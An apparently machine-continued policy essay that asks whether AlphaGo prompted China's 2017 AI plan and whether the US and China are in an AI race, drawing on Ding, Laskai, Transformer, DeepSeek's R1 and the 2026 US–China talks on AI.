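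China has also long made plans for promising technologies. Ding compares AI with biotechnology, for which the government began a modest programme in the 1980s, set up a national centre to coordinate the work and established thirty key laboratories under a 1988 State Council policy. It allotted around 1.5 billion yuan to the field between 1986 and 2000 through its main research fund. None of this required a shock like AlphaGo's victory. A State Council plan for AI was probably coming eventually, but neither slow growth nor a habit of planning explains why it came in July 2017.

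### A ministry's bid for control

Some people who read the plan closely in its first weeks thought bureaucratic politics explained it. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in August 2017, Lorand Laskai argued that officials in all likelihood already knew AI was a priority, since ministries, Shanghai, Tianjin and the big internet companies were all working on it. He concluded that the plan was partly an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to regain control of high technology from other ministries and the scientific academies.

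Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the translators, took a similar view. They called the ministry "waning" and thought AI would help keep it relevant, although private companies were more likely to lead development. The two plans fit this reading. The three-year plan of 2016 gave four agencies the job of advancing the AI industry. The 2017 plan called for an office inside the science ministry and, Ding notes, left out the other three. Their exclusion was brief, as the industry ministry issued its own AI plan that December, and the number of offices involved had risen to 15 when the new office opened.

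Kania, also one of the translators, gave the reading closest to the Sputnik story, writing that China's leaders saw innovation, particularly in AI, as a core part of international competition. DigiChina, the project that published the translation, still presented these as separate views in its retrospective *AI Policy and China*, and added that the plan's drafters might admit their targets were educated guesses.

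Neither Laskai nor the translators mentioned AlphaGo in these commentaries. Kania's omission is striking because she had published an article on AlphaGo and the Chinese military only weeks before. Evidently an expert could explain the plan without the match, though she may still have thought it relevant. The bureaucratic explanation is also compatible with AlphaGo's influence. A ministry that wanted its authority back had good reason to exploit a famous defeat, but none of these writers shows that it did.

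### Cause or accelerator?

Defenders of the Sputnik story can answer much of this by pointing out that a shock can speed up or enlarge a project already under way, as Sputnik did with the American space programme. Without AlphaGo, the academy's study might not have become a national strategy.

The megaproject list gives them some support. In July 2016 the government named fifteen technologies for the years to 2030, including quantum communication and neuroscience, but not AI. Seven months later it added AI as the sixteenth. Another 2016 plan, for emerging industries, put AI sixth among 69 tasks. By July 2017 the State Council had issued a plan specifically for AI. Ding himself stresses how recent the change was, and says the government had not previously made AI such an explicit priority or funded it substantially.

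The same sequence is also a problem for defenders of the Sputnik claim. If AlphaGo made officials reconsider their strategy immediately, it is odd that they left AI off the list four months after the match, when the academy already had a proposal. The list may have been settled by then. But AI's promotion in February 2017 also followed the White House reports and the wins of the online player Master, so the match in Seoul is only one of several possible reasons for it. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of Chinese AI policy (2025) puts the start of close attention from the top leadership in 2017. This suggests that leaders reacted more slowly than the Sputnik story implies, even if someone senior had approved the academy's work in 2016.

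A draft of AI 2.0 from before 9 March 2016 would be the best evidence of how much AlphaGo influenced the plan. If the draft already contained the 2030 goal and a comparable budget, AlphaGo added little. If it described an ordinary research programme and the next draft described a national strategy, something enlarged the plan that spring, and AlphaGo would be the obvious candidate. The leader's approval mentioned in the Fudan notice could be just as useful, since its date and stated reasons would show whether the leader had the match in mind. Any record of why officials reopened the megaproject list for AI would also help.

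Without access to such papers, a researcher could compare AI with the fifteen technologies on the July 2016 list, such as quantum communication and neuroscience, which had no equivalent of AlphaGo's televised victory. If they went from proposal to national plan about as quickly as AI did, China's normal planning process would be enough to explain the pace. If AI moved much faster, there would be a stronger case that something sped it up, though the comparison could not separate AlphaGo's influence from that of the White House reports.

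## Did AlphaGo start a US–China AI race?

The claim that AlphaGo started a race assumes that it prompted China's 2017 AI plan and that the plan then alarmed Americans. The first step is uncertain, because Chinese engineers were already working on AI 2.0 when Lee Sedol lost his first game. The second is much easier to document.

### How the label changed sides

In July 2017, "Sputnik moment" referred to a shock to China. Americans soon began to use the phrase about their own country, comparing the State Council's plan to the Soviet satellite. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 essay for Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding mention Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary who wanted China's advances to inspire a national effort like the one that followed the Soviet launch. A column in the South China Morning Post noted that the plan had become known as a Sputnik moment for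 Washington.

Eric Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, but American labs were still ahead in 2025. His dates were the three target dates in the Chinese plan, so he seems to have treated a government's ambitions as a forecast.

Ding said in 2023 that many Western observers had assumed from the plan that China was already a leader in AI, and he partly blamed the plan for a persistent overestimate of Chinese capabilities. The plan's list of Chinese weaknesses gave those observers little reason to think so, and neither did the level of investment. The South China Morning Post column cited research that put investment in Chinese AI at $2.6 billion over four and a half years, a seventh of the American total.

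The Foreign Affairs essay reviewed *AI Superpowers* and argued that Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI, had made the same mistake. Lee claimed that the age of discovery in AI was over and that an age of data had begun, which would favour China. The three reviewers replied that deep learning was still advancing through many smaller innovations, and that data is useful mostly for the questions it concerns. Records of what Chinese shoppers buy, for example, won't help an army much. Lee had warned against treating AI as an arms race, but the reviewers thought his warning came too late in a book that so exaggerated China's advantages. They reported that a Google search for "AI arms race" gave fewer than 300 results from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Result counts are a crude measure, but such a large increase probably reflects a real change.

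### From alarm to policy

Sputnik led to a new American space agency within a year, but the American response to China's 2017 plan took longer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing began with the plan's release, and describes Defense Secretary Mark Esper calling on technology firms in 2019 to work with the military because of China's ambitions. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, more than five years after the State Council released the plan.

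The commission's words link Chinese planning to American policy fairly directly. But by 2022 officials had other reasons to act. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and some people in Washington had come to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any mental work a person can, would gain permanent dominance. This idea came more from language models than from a Chinese planning document, and had very little to do with Go. The Pentagon had also been relying on AI and robotics to keep its lead since before the match in Seoul, and Chinese officers knew this, so some military competition over AI was already under way.

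Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved in cycles since 2017, following the leadership's view of the economy and of how China's technology compares with others'. Williams (2025), in The Washington Quarterly, describes Xi Jinping as rallying the country to outpace the United States in AI, with self-sufficiency against possible American restrictions among his aims. The chip controls gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence because they were building their own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

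Here each government is clearly reacting to the other, as a race requires, but the evidence is much stronger after October 2022 than in the years just after AlphaGo's matches.

### The case that the race is real

In their Belfer Center essay, Graham Allison and Schmidt call AI an existential priority for the Chinese Communist Party and describe a race that the United States "can and must win". They feared that China would overtake America in applying AI within a decade. Gregory Allen had made a similar case in 2017, and he and Elsa Kania cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as a sign of its advantage in building up strategic industries. Zwetsloot and colleagues answered that the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on capital investment in its chip business alone in 2017.

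American officials now take the race for granted. *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026), a Brookings Institution podcast, played a recording of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Some people in China talk the same way. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) reported an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system or see its power decline.

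Hass's two guests both disliked the race metaphor. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, thought it oversimplified everything. David Edelman, a former Obama official, said that Americans mostly used it to justify policies after the fact, whereas in China a race was a political and economic imperative. If Edelman is right, the usual American account exaggerates the American side of the race more than the Chinese side.

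In a talk for the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, Ding agreed that AI is a central front in great-power competition. But he disputes the idea of an arms race and the belief that China is ahead or soon will be.

### Missiles, electricity and growth

During the Cold War, analysts could count each side's missiles, but they can't easily count AI this way because the same model might both write advertisements and help plan an air strike. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) makes the related argument that AI is software, closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to a battleship, so many countries and even armed groups will compete over particular uses of it. Ding also groups AI with electricity and the steam engine as a "general-purpose technology" that can change most of the economy.

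Chips can be counted, and American export controls depend on counting them. Analysts also measure data centres by the electricity they use. These figures show how much AI a country can train and run, but not what it uses the AI for or how much its army benefits.

The second part of Ding's case is his 2018 finding that China's planners mainly wanted economic growth. Newer documents fit that. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously without making AGI the goal. So the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal. But Ding himself argues that great powers turn faster growth into military and political influence, and a government that shares his view would pursue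 growth partly to compete.

Ding's most original argument is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, which he distinguishes from invention (the first breakthrough) and innovation (the first practical use). In an interview with The Wire China, he pointed out that the United States was far from the scientific frontier between 1870 and 1914, when Britain and Germany led in chemistry. It overtook Britain because American factories widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan later dominated consumer electronics but was slow to put computers into ordinary businesses, and it never overtook the United States.

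By this standard China looked weak. It ranked around the world's top ten on measures of innovation, such as the reputation of its three best universities, but closer to fortieth on measures of diffusion, such as links between universities and industry. In China Leadership Monitor, Ding attributes an "AI implementation gap" to regulation, too few skilled workers and slow adoption of earlier digital technologies. He has given different counts of universities with at least one researcher who had a paper at an established AI conference, though both put America well ahead. He told The Wire China that there were 29 in China and 159 in America, but in 2023 he had put the numbers, from memory, at about 100 and 400.

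More recent observers see the diffusion contest differently. Edelman said in 2026 that China was "wiring the factory floor" while Americans chased benchmarks. If China now spreads AI faster, Ding's theory would suggest that it has the long-run advantage, and Americans would have more reason to worry than when he first made the argument. His theory is about which kind of lead matters, so it doesn't show that there is no race.

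### The index of 2018

In his 2018 report, Ding built an AI Potential Index to test the claim that China was winning the AI race. The index compared countries on four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, Ding used measurable proxies to calculate a country's share of the world total, so a country with all of the world's AI capability would score 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

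China was ahead only in data. Many people thought this advantage mattered most, so Ding calculated how heavily data would have to count for the two countries to tie. It would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers.

He called the index a first-cut estimate. It could include only things for which he had reliable figures from both countries, and he advised readers to focus on the relative sizes of the scores rather than the exact numbers. In light of his later work, the index is also limited because it mainly compares the ingredients of AI and barely measures how widely businesses use it.

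The index is still useful for checking the fears of 2018, when many people thought China was level or ahead, but it isn't a reliable guide to 2026. In 2023 Ding said that Chinese labs had needed a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3. By June 2026, Edelman put the American lead at three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asked. Ding had also said in 2023 that Chinese companies lacked access to open-source techniques that speed up diffusion. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, and Edelman says that some American firms use Chinese ones because they cost about a twentieth as much as American models.

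### Who gains from the story

According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing said in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI war".

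Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Anthropic has used the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has used it to argue for looser ones.

Commercial and official interests also overlap in China. *This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang to argue that international investors and a state devoted to development now talk about AI in much the same way, although practice varies with local policy and the people involved. This helps explain why the Sputnik phrase suited both an investor like Kai-Fu Lee and the officials whose plan he praised. But the study is about how people talk about AI, and doesn't show that either group invented the competition.

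The claim that the US and China are in an AI race can serve someone's interests and still be true. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026 and warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. He was hardly using China as an excuse to go faster, though his company does gain when its foreign rivals can't buy chips. Transformer, which criticises the race story, discloses that its main funder also supported two research centres that, by its own account, influenced Biden's China policy. These interests are a good reason to check the claim against Chinese documents and spending. Transformer's stronger argument is that this evidence shows no concerted effort by Beijing to pool the country's computing power to reach AGI quickly.

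### DeepSeek, the next Sputnik

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as its American competitors. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

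Huw Roberts objected to the comparison in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argued that China had not surpassed the United States. He said DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before export controls covered them, Western firms had already experimented with many of its techniques, and they could copy the rest because the models were open. He thought a real Sputnik moment would be either a Chinese breakthrough with some other kind of AI or a slow American realisation that China had gained more by putting AI to practical use.

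His test is stricter than the history warrants. America's lag in 1957 was itself largely an illusion, and the panic still changed policy. A better test is whether DeepSeek led the United States to do anything it would not have done otherwise. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out, before the alarm had spread. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 had shown that the president was right. Companies had also announced the $500 billion Stargate project, to build computing infrastructure for OpenAI, before the market fell. In these two cases DeepSeek gave people a new argument for what they were already doing, much as AlphaGo had for Chinese scientists lobbying for money in 2016.

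Liu and Widder see a loop in which officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. American controls led Nvidia to sell China a weaker chip, a Chinese lab did well with it, and Congress took the lab's success as grounds for more controls. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge, similarly warns that the idea of a race may be self-fulfilling. One contributor, Verity Harding, accepts that countries will compete over AI but objects to calling it an arms race, which she thinks encourages nationalism and leaves less room to cooperate. The loop is plausible, but it doesn't make the race imaginary, because a ban on chip sales leaves Chinese labs short of chips whatever the original reason for it.

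*Beyond Sputnik* (July 2026), published by the online arm of the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, rejects the phrase. It attributes the phrase to a "Cold War mentality" among Western analysts and says that DeepSeek's success reflects a Chinese tradition of sharing benefits with everyone. Yet the State Council's plan had called AI a focus of international competition, and the state news agency Xinhua had celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead. The article is better evidence of how Beijing wants foreigners to see its AI industry than of what drives that industry.

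### Competitors at the negotiating table

The two governments held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. That month Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to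 advanced chips.

The United States and China may be adversaries over AI despite the talks. Ding points out that even during the Cold War, the United States looked for ways to share information with the Soviet Union about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.
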